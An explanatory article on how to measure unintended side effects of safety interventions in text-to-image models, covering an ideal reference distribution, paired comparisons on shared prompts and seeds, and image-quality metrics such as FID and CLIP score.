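# Measuring Unintended Side Effects of Safety Interventions on Generative Image Models

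## What counts as a side effect of a safety intervention?

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and the image generator inside ChatGPT are well-known examples. These models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, and can reproduce much of what the collections contain, including pornography, gore and the styles of living artists. Developers therefore add safety interventions, which are measures meant to stop a model from producing certain content. The content an intervention is meant to stop is its target.

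An intervention rarely changes only its target. A model that can no longer produce cars may also produce worse buses, and a filter against nudity may block a picture of a swimmer. Researchers find these side effects by comparing the model without the intervention (the base model) to the same model with it (the treated model). They must first decide carefully what the treated model should produce, because even a perfect intervention would change how often harmless pictures appear.

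### How a prompt becomes an image

Much of the published work on side effects uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released diffusion model trained on more than two billion English image-caption pairs. During training, the developers add increasing amounts of random noise to each picture until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure random noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, and subtracts a small part of the estimate. It repeats this around 50 times because removing the noise in one step is extremely hard, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion*.

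The prompt enters through a text encoder, usually one called CLIP, which converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. At every step, each region of the unfinished picture weighs those lists and draws most on the ones that matter there, so that "red" in "a red car beside a tree" ends up on the car. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the field, describe this mechanism, cross-attention, as the place where words and picture regions line up. To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program also computes a noise estimate without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

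$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z, y) - \epsilon(z)]$$

Here $z$ is the unfinished picture, $y$ the prompt and $s$ the strength of the exaggeration.

A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. The same prompt gives a different picture with each seed, so a prompt corresponds to a distribution of pictures. A thousand seeds for "a dog in a park" might give 300 retrievers, 50 poodles and a few parks with no dog. Interventions shift these proportions, so one odd picture is weak evidence of a side effect.

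Some recent systems instead generate images token by token, much as a language model produces text. An encoder cuts pictures into small pieces and assigns each piece a code from a fixed list. The model predicts the codes one after another, each time using the prompt and the codes so far, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. This lets developers build image generation into a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded natively in the architecture of GPT-4o, a model that also handles text. Randomness enters at every code rather than once at the start, but a prompt still has a distribution of pictures, so the definitions below still apply.

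### Where developers can intervene

The earliest intervention is training-data filtering, in which developers run classifiers over the training images and remove those that show the target, so the model has few examples to learn from. Filtering may not cover every part of the system. Schramowski and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual material before training the diffusion model but used a text encoder trained without such a filter.

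Concept erasure edits a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned) so that it no longer produces a target concept, such as Van Gogh's style, when a prompt names it. Some methods train the model a little further until a prompt naming the target has the same effect as an empty prompt or a harmless substitute. Others calculate the new weights directly. Developers can edit the text encoder, cross-attention or the denoising network. Many papers call all these methods unlearning, though Xie and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training examples.

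Steering corrects the image as it forms, without changing the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, introduced by Schramowski and colleagues, computes a third noise estimate from a list of unwanted content (violence, nudity, drug use and so on) and pushes the image away from that content, but only in the parts of the estimate where the image is moving toward it. The correction begins immediately in the strongest setting and after 15 steps in the weakest, by which time the composition is already in place. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which a separately trained controller sets the direction and strength of the correction at every step while the base model stays frozen.

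In prompt rewriting, a language model edits the request before the generator receives it, replacing wording that would lead to the targeted content. Prompts can also be rewritten for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons over a basic prompt and uses web searches to produce a final image. In such a system, text that the user never typed may have a large effect on the image.

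OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the image system, a monitor that blocks unacceptable input text or images, and a final check of the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also filters its training data. A user of a commercial product therefore gets the combined effect of several interventions, and it may be hard to tell from outside which of them changed a picture.

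### The ideal result

Imagine an intervention that does its job and nothing more. For each prompt, take the base model's distribution of images, strike out every image that shows the target, and scale up the rest until the probabilities add to 100 percent again. If $q(y)$ is the share of target images that the base model produces for prompt $y$, then for every image $x$ without the target

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x \mid y)}{1 - q(y)}$$

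and the probability of every other image is zero. Researchers who design interventions use the same construction. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which carries over to text a method first made for images, defines its safe distribution by multiplying the data distribution by one for safe items and by zero for unsafe ones, before rescaling.

A side effect is any departure from this ideal among images without the target. Target images that still get through are a separate fault, because the intervention was meant to prevent them.

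Take an invented case. The prompt is "people at the beach in summer", the target is nudity, and the pictures fall into four kinds.

| Kind of image | Base model | Ideal | Treated model | Departure from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude people | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People in swimwear | 40% | 50% | 12% | −38 points |
| People in ordinary clothes | 30% | 37.5% | 66% | +28.5 points |
| Empty beach | 10% | 12.5% | 22% | +9.5 points |

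The treated model produces no nudes, so it scores perfectly on the usual test of effectiveness. But the treatment also removed most of the swimwear images. Of every 100 pictures the model now produces, 38 would have to change category to match the ideal mix.

A plain before-and-after comparison mismeasures side effects. Clothed people rise from 30 to 66 percent, but 7.5 of those 36 points are their proportional share of the percentage that nudes had taken up. The comparison can also hide a side effect. If swimwear had stayed at 40 percent, it would seem unaffected, although it should have risen to 50. Ratios between harmless kinds of image avoid both errors because rescaling doesn't change them. The base model and the ideal both produce four swimwear pictures for every three clothed ones, while the treated model produces two for every eleven.

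The calculation is easier for most prompts. The base model does not produce nudes for "a bowl of fruit", so $q$ is zero, the ideal is the base model itself, and any systematic change is a side effect. For "a nude portrait", nearly every image shows the target, so $q$ is close to one. The formula then scales up the base model's few images without the target until they make up the whole distribution, and it is undefined if $q$ is exactly one. A refusal seems acceptable for such prompts.

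Why share out the freed 20 percent in proportion, rather than give it all to, say, the clothed people? Because that disturbs the base model least. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, make this their principle: among all distributions that suppress the target enough, choose the one closest to the original. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For complete removal, the argument takes one line. Any distribution $p$ without target images satisfies

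$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ideal}}) - \log(1 - q)$$

and since the last term is the same for every such $p$, the total is smallest when $p$ equals the ideal. George and colleagues work with a softer version. They multiply each image's probability by $\exp(-\beta E)$, where $E$ measures how strongly the image shows the target and should be near zero for harmless images, and then rescale. As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the strike-out rule.

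The condition on harmless images is important because many steering methods rely on a safety score. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that such a score can correctly rank safe images above unsafe ones and still pull the output away from the original distribution. In the beach example, suppose a classifier scores nudes 0, swimwear 0.3, clothed people 0.9 and the empty beach 1, and the steering multiplies each probability by the score. The ranking is correct, but after rescaling, swimwear has a probability of about 24 percent instead of 50. To reach the ideal, the score would have to be equal for all harmless images, even borderline ones.

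George and colleagues ran into the same problem when they erased the cartoon character Pikachu from Stable Diffusion. Their method penalises an image only if its resemblance to the target passes a threshold. With the threshold, 76 percent of images for related concepts and 88 percent for general ones still showed the concept named in the prompt. When they removed the threshold, so that every image was penalised to some degree, those figures fell to 8 and 49 percent. Erasure of Pikachu rose only from 99 to 100 percent, so anyone who measured erasure alone would have preferred the version that did more damage to other concepts.

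In principle, a developer could achieve the ideal by using a perfect output filter to discard each target image and trying again with a new seed. On the beach prompt, this would take 1.25 attempts per picture on average. Real filters misjudge images, however, and many products return a refusal instead of trying again. Steering could also achieve the ideal exactly if the correction at each step had a weight equal to the odds that the current noisy picture comes from an unsafe image rather than a safe one. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that nobody can compute this weight directly because it requires a pass over all the safe data, roughly the whole training set, at every step. Researchers therefore use the ideal as a reference point and estimate the distance to it from samples, mostly with paired comparisons on the same prompts and seeds.

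Another possible baseline is a "retain-only" model, whose training data never contained the target. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares erased models with this baseline. The researchers trained retain-only models on a collection of pictures in 50 artistic styles, leaving out three. When prompted for a Van Gogh, these models produced a wrong but consistent style, heavy on browns and blues with wavy backgrounds, which reappeared when the researchers repeated the training with other seeds. Two erased models, which a style classifier had scored at 98 and 100 percent for successful removal, produced pictures with no particular style. On the researchers' own distance measure, two retain-only models were 1.9 apart, and erasure increased the distance from the retain-only model from 108 for the base model to 209 and 328 for the two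 erased models.

When someone has a legal right to have their pictures removed from a model, the correct standard seems to be a model trained without those pictures, which George and colleagues also call the gold standard. Under this standard, data filtering could have no side effects by definition, however much else the model failed to learn, because a model trained on filtered data is itself a retain-only model. Schramowski and colleagues expect such losses and advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data. They assume, without testing it, that doing so would weaken the model's ability to recognise and suppress related content later. Retraining a large model for comparison is also expensive. The disagreement is probably widest on prompts that name the target, where side effects are least at issue.

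### Where the target ends

Identifying a side effect requires deciding which images contain the content the intervention targets. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as sexual content, not other provocative images. At medium strength, their steering put figures in, for example, a bikini, and stronger settings added more clothing, up to something like a dress. Whether the dress is an improvement depends on who is using the model. Schramowski and colleagues observe that an adult artist may find nudity in an oil painting perfectly acceptable, while it would be a problem for a child.

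If the target in the beach example is widened from nudity to nudity and swimwear, the ideal output becomes 75 percent clothed people and 25 percent empty beach. The treated model still produces 12 percent swimwear, 66 percent clothed people and 22 percent empty beach, but the swimwear now counts as target material that the intervention failed to remove. The other two categories keep the base model's exact three-to-one ratio, so the 38-point side effect disappears. The only remaining problem is that the intervention did not go quite far enough.

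Objects raise the same difficulty, because erasing "car" could also be meant to erase "red car". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges concepts in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "car" above "red car" and "small red car". Under its definition, erasing a concept should remove it and everything below it, and leave the rest alone. If the target is "car", losing the ability to generate a red car is a success, and losing the ability to generate a bus is a side effect. If the target is "red car", losing blue cars is a side effect. The test set has 64 prompts for each of 79 objects, or 5,056 in total, so when "car" is the target, 64 prompts should fail and the other 4,992 should work as before.

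But the tree sorts prompts, and a target can appear in images whose prompts never mention it. Suppose the target is cars, which appear in most photographs of city streets. The tree treats "a city street" as a prompt to preserve. Under the ideal distribution, the treated model should produce only the car-free streets that the base model occasionally generated, perhaps pedestrian lanes and old alleys, so a large change in how its streets look would not count as a side effect. The image-based rule seems better for nudity or gore, since the intervention should protect users who encounter them without asking. The choice is less clear for an artist's style or a trademark.

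The boundary between intended effects and side effects also changes over time. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's lead for model behaviour, describes the launch of image generation in GPT-4o as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. A refusal that was correct under the old policy could become a side effect under the new one, even if the filter stayed the same. Evaluators can at least define the boundary before they start counting and report borderline images separately, so that readers with a different policy can recalculate the totals.

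### The kinds of side effect that researchers measure

The side effect that erasure papers discuss most is damage to related concepts. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, erasing "red car" also spoiled "red bus". In another, after they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant. They also count it as a side effect when an erased concept returns through its subclasses, such as when cars still appear after "vehicle" is erased, but here that counts as failed removal.

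Loss of general ability shows up on prompts unrelated to the target, as blurrier pictures, missing objects or less variety. George and colleagues trained one version of their Pikachu model simply to maximise a reward for Pikachu-free images. It removed Pikachu 98 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of its images for general prompts still matched the prompt. A test that checks only whether the target is absent would not detect this loss.

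An intervention can change who appears in the pictures without having a side effect in the strict sense. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt for "a person sunbathing" gives 60 women and 40 men in 100 images, and that 20 of the women and none of the men are nude. Removing only the nude images leaves 40 women and 40 men, so the share of women falls from 60 to 50 percent. Real rates of nudity can also differ between groups. For prompts of the form "<country> body", Schramowski and colleagues found explicit nudity in more than 75 percent of Stable Diffusion's images for Japan, against an average of 35 percent across 50 countries. A researcher who finds a demographic shift after an intervention against nudity has to work out how much of it comes from removing the nude images.

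Filters can also result in no image at all, an outcome missing from the beach table. When a filter blocks a harmless request, the whole loss is a side effect. Safety evaluations often cannot detect this loss because all their prompts aim at a violation. In the main safety test of OpenAI's Images 2.5 card, most of these prompts ended in a safe picture. For one of the two models, 77 percent ended in a safe picture, 21.9 percent in a block and 1.09 percent in an unsafe picture that reached the user. For sexual content, the share blocked rose to 89.1 percent. These figures describe how well the filters stop bad requests, but testers must also send harmless requests to learn how many of those the filters block.

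## Why compare images made from the same prompt and seed?

To estimate a side effect, an evaluator needs two sets of images that differ only because of the intervention. The usual method is a paired comparison, in which the evaluator writes a list of prompts, picks a few seeds for each, and runs each prompt-seed pair through both the base model and the treated model. All other settings stay the same, including the sampler (the procedure that turns the network's noise estimates into a finished picture), the number of steps, the image size and the strength $s$ with which the model follows the prompt.

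In their test of concept erasure, Saha and colleagues used identical seeds for the unedited and edited models. They generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 images per model, so each picture from an edited model has a counterpart that the base model made from the same prompt and noise. If the prompt is "small red bus" and only the edited model's picture lacks a bus, the base model could evidently make a bus from that noise. An unlucky seed is then a weaker explanation for the missing bus than it would be if the edited model's picture were the only one available.

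Comparing images made from the same prompt and seed usually gives a more accurate estimate of the average difference when the number of images is limited. Sharma (2025) points out in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that a comparison with independent seeds is also unbiased, so with enough images it would give the same answer.

### How a shared seed reduces the noise

Let $A$ be the base model's score on an image and $B$ the treated model's score on its partner. The score might be 1 if the picture shows what the prompt asked for and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the difference, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is

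$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If the evaluator draws prompts and seeds independently for each model, the covariance is zero and the two models' variances add. If the models share prompts and seeds and tend to succeed and fail on the same combinations, the covariance is positive and offsets part of that sum. Averaging over $n$ independent pairs divides the variance by $n$ in both cases.

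Researchers who simulate factories and call centres have used this method for decades under the name "common random numbers". *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) explains that researchers compare alternative systems under similar conditions so that any difference comes from the systems rather than from random fluctuations. For example, two staffing plans for a call centre should be tested on the same simulated callers. *FlowCred* (2026) applies the same variance formula to text-to-video generation, comparing candidate prompts on matched seeds.

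For image models, the covariance comes partly from the prompts, since some are hard for both models. The rest comes from the seeds, because the starting noise affects the layout of the picture. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts asking for four of an object, generating 512 images from every combination of eight seeds, eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds. With seed 23, the objects often occupied very small areas and frequently failed to appear properly. Seed 50 generally worked better. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that certain seeds consistently produce grayscale images, large areas of sky or borders around the picture, and that the seed also affects the position, size and depth of objects. An intervention that leaves most of the model intact probably preserves most of these tendencies. For example, a seed that crowds four cats into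 a corner under the base model will often do so under the treated model, and both will fail the prompt.

In an invented example, the base model succeeds on 90 percent of harmless prompts, the treated model succeeds on 85 percent, and the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.6. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.) The expected results for 1,000 pairs are as follows.

| | Treated model succeeds | Treated model fails |
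|---|---|---|
| Base model succeeds | 829 | 71 |
| Base model fails | 21 | 79 |

The variance of a score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p(1-p)$, which gives 0.09 for the base model and 0.1275 for the treated one. With independent images, the variance of the difference is the sum, 0.2175. With paired images it is

$$0.2175 - 2 \times 0.6 \times \sqrt{0.09 \times 0.1275} \approx 0.089$$

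or about 41 percent of the unpaired value. With 1,000 images per model, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true difference, falls from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.9. To get the same precision from independent images, the evaluator would need about 2,450 per model.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the 92 pairs in the table on which the two models disagree. The other 908 of the 1,000 pairs contribute nothing to the estimated difference. The treated model lost 71 pairs and gained 21, a net drop of 5 points. Even if it had lost 50 and gained none, which would give the same drop, the correlation would have reached only about 0.79, because two models with different success rates can't agree on every pair. The variance would then have been about 22 percent of the unpaired value.

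The correlation depends on the model, the intervention and the score. Sharma measured it in an economic simulator, comparing learned government policies with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale. The paired 95 percent interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which was too wide to show whether inequality had fallen. Image generators may well give lower correlations. If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't affect the estimate's precision, and if it is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. Evaluators can calculate the correlation from their own pairs instead of assuming a value.

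### How much the seed changes a picture

An experiment on prompt theft gives a sense of how large seed effects are. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) studied whether someone could recover a secret prompt by generating candidate images and comparing them with a published one. They suspected that the comparison would fail if the thief used the wrong seed.

To test this, they generated an original picture for each of 1,000 prompts. They then made two variants of each picture, one with the same seed but a different style term, such as "oil painting" or "cinematic lighting", and one with the same wording but a different seed. They measured each variant's distance from the original in three ways. Latent error compares the compressed representations that the generator works with. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures, and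 is designed to track what people perceive. CLIP distance compares what the pictures seem to be about. Lower values mean the pictures are more alike.

| Median distance from the original | Same seed, one style term changed | Same wording, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent error | about 0.25 | about 1 |
| LPIPS | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |
| CLIP distance | about 0.12 | about 0.19 |

On all three measures, a new seed changed the picture more than a new style term did, and the differences were far too consistent to be chance. Mächtle and colleagues also tested how close to the original noise a thief would have to get. They gradually shifted the starting noise away from the original and found that the seed began to matter more than the style term at a mean squared distance of about 0.1. Two unrelated seeds are about 2 apart on that scale, so even fairly similar noise isn't close enough.

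If an evaluator compares individual pictures made by the base and treated models with different seeds, the effect of the seeds will probably obscure the effect of an intervention that changes pictures about as much as swapping one style term would. The problem seems less severe for measures that focus on meaning. In the experiment, a new seed had four times the effect of a new style term on latent error but only about 1.6 times the effect on CLIP distance. The experiment varied style terms rather than subjects, and changing "dog" to "alien" would presumably have had a larger effect.

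### The base model compared with itself

Before attributing a difference to an intervention, an evaluator should know how large a difference appears without one. The simplest check is to run the base model twice on the same prompts, with new seeds the second time, and score the two batches as if one came from a treated model. Any difference is due to chance, so repeating the check several times gives the range of differences that chance alone produces.

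In the invented example, the base model has an expected success rate of 90 percent. If it generated two batches of 1,000 images with different seeds, their success rates would differ by more than 2.6 points about one time in twenty. So if a treated model scored 2 points lower on fresh seeds, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the treatment or the change of seeds caused the drop. Chance differences are usually smaller when the models share seeds, so 2.6 points is a cautious threshold for that comparison.

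In an experiment by Mächtle and colleagues, one unchanged model generated images from the same prompt with different seeds, and the median LPIPS distance between the original and the variant was about 0.7. If an evaluator compared images from a base model and a treated model using different seeds, a distance of 0.7 would therefore not be evidence that the intervention had an effect. With the same seed, that distance would suggest that the intervention had changed the image about as much as a new seed would. The distance produced by a new seed varies between models and prompt lists, so each study has to measure its own.

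*SHIFT* (2026) reports seed variation next to the effect of erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy. The test used 80 prompts with nine seeds each and the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. The score for Snoopy fell from 28.01 to 14.38, while the base model's own average varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Nobody needs a careful design to see an effect that large. But for the concepts that were supposed to survive, the drops were much closer to the seed variation:

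| Concept | Base model | Treated model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 26.72 ± 0.62 | 25.46 ± 0.46 | 1.26 |
| SpongeBob | 27.94 ± 0.51 | 27.34 ± 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Pikachu | 27.17 ± 0.40 | 27.00 ± 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Dog | 24.70 ± 0.30 | 24.36 ± 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Legislator | 21.89 ± 0.56 | 21.28 ± 0.45 | 0.61 |

*SHIFT* concludes that the degradation is small but systematic, because all five scores went down. That seems right for the group as a whole, but the evidence for individual concepts is uneven. Averaging over nine seeds reduces the uncertainty to about a third of the standard deviations in the table, so the drop for dogs is about three times its standard error, while the drop for Pikachu is only about equal to its standard error. Reporting the change in each seed's score would be more informative than reporting two separate standard deviations, because it would compare images made from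 the same seed. Formal significance tests make such judgments more reliable.

New image seeds don't capture all the randomness involved. Many erasure methods train the model further, which adds randomness of its own, such as the order of the examples. Two runs of the same erasure method may therefore damage different things. *SHIFT* and similar comparisons of one base model with one treated model can't reveal this, however many images they use. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same problem in the training of language models. The researchers had been ranking training recipes by single scores, as if a repeat run would give the same score. When they repeated an unchanged recipe with new training seeds, the variation was roughly twice the 3.4-point margin that comes from having only 1,000 test items. The size of that variation may not carry over to image models, but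 developers can run the same check by erasing a concept several times with different training seeds and seeing whether the same side effects return.

### When a different picture is no worse

Paired images can differ greatly even when the intervention has done no harm. Suppose the prompt is "a dog in a park". The base model produces a retriever with seed 1 and a poodle with seed 2, and the treated model does the reverse. Nearly every pixel has changed in both pairs, but the model still produces the same mix of dogs. The intervention therefore has no side effect under the definition of a side effect as a departure from the ideal distribution.

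Mächtle and colleagues measured a real example that is nearly as clear. Changing the seed produced a picture that was 0.76 away from the original on LPIPS but only 0.07 away on CLIP distance. The two pictures looked very different but apparently showed much the same thing.

Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024), in *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, nevertheless make the change between paired pictures their main measure of damage. For every prompt outside the target, they generate a picture from the original model and one from the erased model with the same seed, calculate the LPIPS distance, and average:

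$$I = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,g}\big[\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(\theta_0, c, g),\, G(\theta_u, c, g)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $g$ is the seed, and $G$ is the image that the original model $\theta_0$ or the erased model $\theta_u$ produces from them. The paper calls the result integrity, and a lower value is better.

Broader scores can overlook real damage. Two existing methods for erasing Van Gogh's style also impaired the model's ability to paint like Vermeer. Two standard scores, which average over large and varied sets of prompts, stayed close to those of the original model. But the distance between the original and edited models' images for the same prompt and seed rose clearly, and the loss of Vermeer's style was visible when the images were compared.

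The measure takes the base model's picture as the correct answer, though. That makes sense for a designer who has saved a prompt and seed and wants the same picture next month. But most users who ask for a dog in a park would accept any good picture of one, so the treated model shouldn't be penalized for swapping the retriever and the poodle. The paired distance is probably most useful for finding prompts where something has changed. A judge then has to decide whether the new picture satisfies the prompt, and record improvements as well as losses. If 71 pictures had stopped satisfying their prompts and 71 others had started to, 142 outcomes would have changed, but the treated model would follow prompts as well as before.

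### Where seed pairing weakens

Shared seeds help only if the two models turn the same noise into related pictures. This is plausible for a model and its lightly edited copy, but less obvious for data filtering, where developers may train the treated model from scratch.

Separately trained diffusion models often produce similar images from the same starting noise. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven models that differed in architecture and training method but had learned from the same collection of small photographs. Using deterministic samplers, which add no randomness after the start, they gave each pair of models the same 10,000 noise inputs and counted how often the two images passed a threshold of strong similarity. The least similar pair passed it about 70 percent of the time. *The Journey,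 Not the Destination* (2023) reports a similar tendency in Stable Diffusion, a larger model. Several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) produced much more similar images with a fixed seed than with independent seeds.

Filtering, however, changes the training set. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained models on two sets of 30,000 face photographs with no picture in common. The same noise still produced similar faces. They attribute much of this similarity to simple statistics that the two sets share, the average picture and the way pixel values vary together. When they divided the photographs so that these statistics differed, the models' outputs were much less similar. A filter that removes a small and varied set of images may therefore preserve most of the similarity between images made from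 the same noise, while one that removes most pictures of bare skin could weaken it, especially for pictures of people. Researchers should measure the correlation for a retrained model rather than assume it is high.

The sampler can also break the pairing. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise is only a small part of the randomness. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) separated the effects of starting noise and added noise in models trained on photographs of faces. The similarity of the final pictures, where 1 means identical in direction, averaged 0.91 when two runs shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. The starting noise hardly mattered in this set-up, since among runs with the same added noise, similarity was 0.93 when they also shared the starting noise and 0.89 when they didn't.

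A seed normally fixes both the starting noise and the noise added during sampling, because the software draws both from one stream of random numbers. But if the treated model draws even one extra random number, or takes a different number of steps, its noise no longer matches the original model's. Emmerling and colleagues avoided this by generating all the noise in advance and passing it to the sampler. Evaluators can do the same, or use a deterministic sampler if the intervention allows it.

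Differences between machines cause subtler problems. Chips and number formats differ in how they round, and small rounding differences may grow over dozens of steps. The same seed can also produce different noise on a different device, because the software may use another random number generator. Mächtle and colleagues found a related problem in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. When PyTorch generates noise on a CPU, it uses only the last 32 binary digits of the seed, so two different large seeds can produce identical noise and lead an evaluator to count the same image twice.

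Generating a batch of images from one random stream creates another risk, because each image's noise then depends on its place in the batch. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) uses a separate seed for every image to keep its comparisons paired. Before a study begins, it is worth running the base model twice with the same seeds on the equipment planned for the two models. The two sets of images should match almost exactly. This check might have caught the kind of error that Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) report in *I-CARE*, where images meant to share seeds did not.

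Closed commercial services often don't let users set the seed. Models that generate images token by token are also hard to pair by seed, because once two versions choose different tokens, all their later choices build on different sequences. An outside evaluator can still send the same prompts to both versions and pair the images by prompt, although the service may rewrite some of the prompts.

Prompt pairing removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. In the invented example with success rates of 90 and 85 percent, 80 percent of the prompts might be easy, with success rates of 98 percent for the base model and 95 percent for the treated one, and the rest hard, with rates of 58 and 45 percent. With one image per prompt from each model and independent seeds, the correlation between paired outcomes is about 0.3, and the variance of the difference is about 71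 percent of what it would be with a separate random selection of prompts for each model. Almost all the remaining variance comes from the seeds. The evaluator can reduce it by requesting several images per prompt from each model and comparing the success rates for each prompt.

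## How are changes in images scored?

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. In *EMMA*, a benchmark of concept erasure, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) used a method called ESD to erase artists' styles from Stable Diffusion. The average score on the most common measure of image quality improved from 111 to 86 (lower is better). But when they asked the model for images in the styles of artists similar to the erased one, the share in which a classifier found the right style fell from 69 to 20 percent.

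### Distances between sets of images

The measure that improved was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two whole sets of images. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, converts each image into 2,048 numbers describing its visual features. For each set, the evaluator calculates the average features $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. Then

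$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so a treated model's FID could stay exactly the same even if it drew a dog for every cat prompt and a cat for every dog prompt.

FID also leaves out everything about the features except their averages and covariances. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until these statistics resembled those of a set of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 other real photographs scored 58.6. An intervention is unlikely to cause anything so extreme by accident. A more practical problem is that FID is the same when the two sets are swapped, so it doesn't show whether the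 treated model's pictures have become more or less varied.

Why would real photographs score 58.6 against other real photographs? FID is too high when it comes from a limited number of images. In another of Chen's comparisons, two sets from the same collection of small photographs had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 2.0 with 25,000, although the true distance was zero. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found that the error follows a simple pattern:

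$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of generated images, and $K$ depends on the generator. Using the same $N$ for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators with identical architectures, and the one that scored better with few images scored worse with many. $K$ is probably similar for a base model and a lightly edited copy, but an intervention that reduces the variety of images could change $K$.

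Because the pattern is regular, evaluators can correct for it. Suppose the true FID is 10 and $K$ is 20,000. The expected score is 14 with 5,000 images and 12 with 10,000. Doubling the second score and subtracting the first gives 10, whatever the value of $K$. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help, because every repeat would have the same bias. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with many features this bias can be much larger than the random variation, and develops corrections that remove more of the bias.

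Related measures avoid some of these problems. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same features but has no such bias. A newer measure, CMMD, replaces Inception's features with CLIP's. *M3-Score* (2026) cites evidence that CMMD behaves consistently in cases where FID disagrees with human raters or where FID scores improve as images get more distorted. All these measures still reduce two large sets of images to one number.

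The choice of reference images matters as much as the formula. Comparing the treated model's images with real photographs measures how photographic they look. Comparing them with the base model's images measures how much the intervention changed them, which is closer to the definition of a side effect. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made both comparisons, using 30,000 captions of everyday photographs as prompts. An erasure method called MACE raised the distance to real photographs only from 13.2 to 13.3, the best result of the seven methods tested. But its distance from the base model's images was 4.6, and four of the other methods scored lower. The base model scores zero on this second comparison only because its images are compared with themselves. New images from the same model with different seeds would score above zero, so evaluators also need that score.

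The reference set probably also explains much of the odd result for artists' styles. Wei and colleagues used real photographs as the reference, but their prompts asked for pictures in the style of Monet or Picasso. If a model can no longer produce those styles and its images look more like photographs, they will be closer to the reference set and its FID will improve.

### Measures of a single image

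The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors, or lists of numbers. The score is based on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) gives the usual version, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero. Many papers, apparently including *SHIFT*, multiply it by 100 instead.

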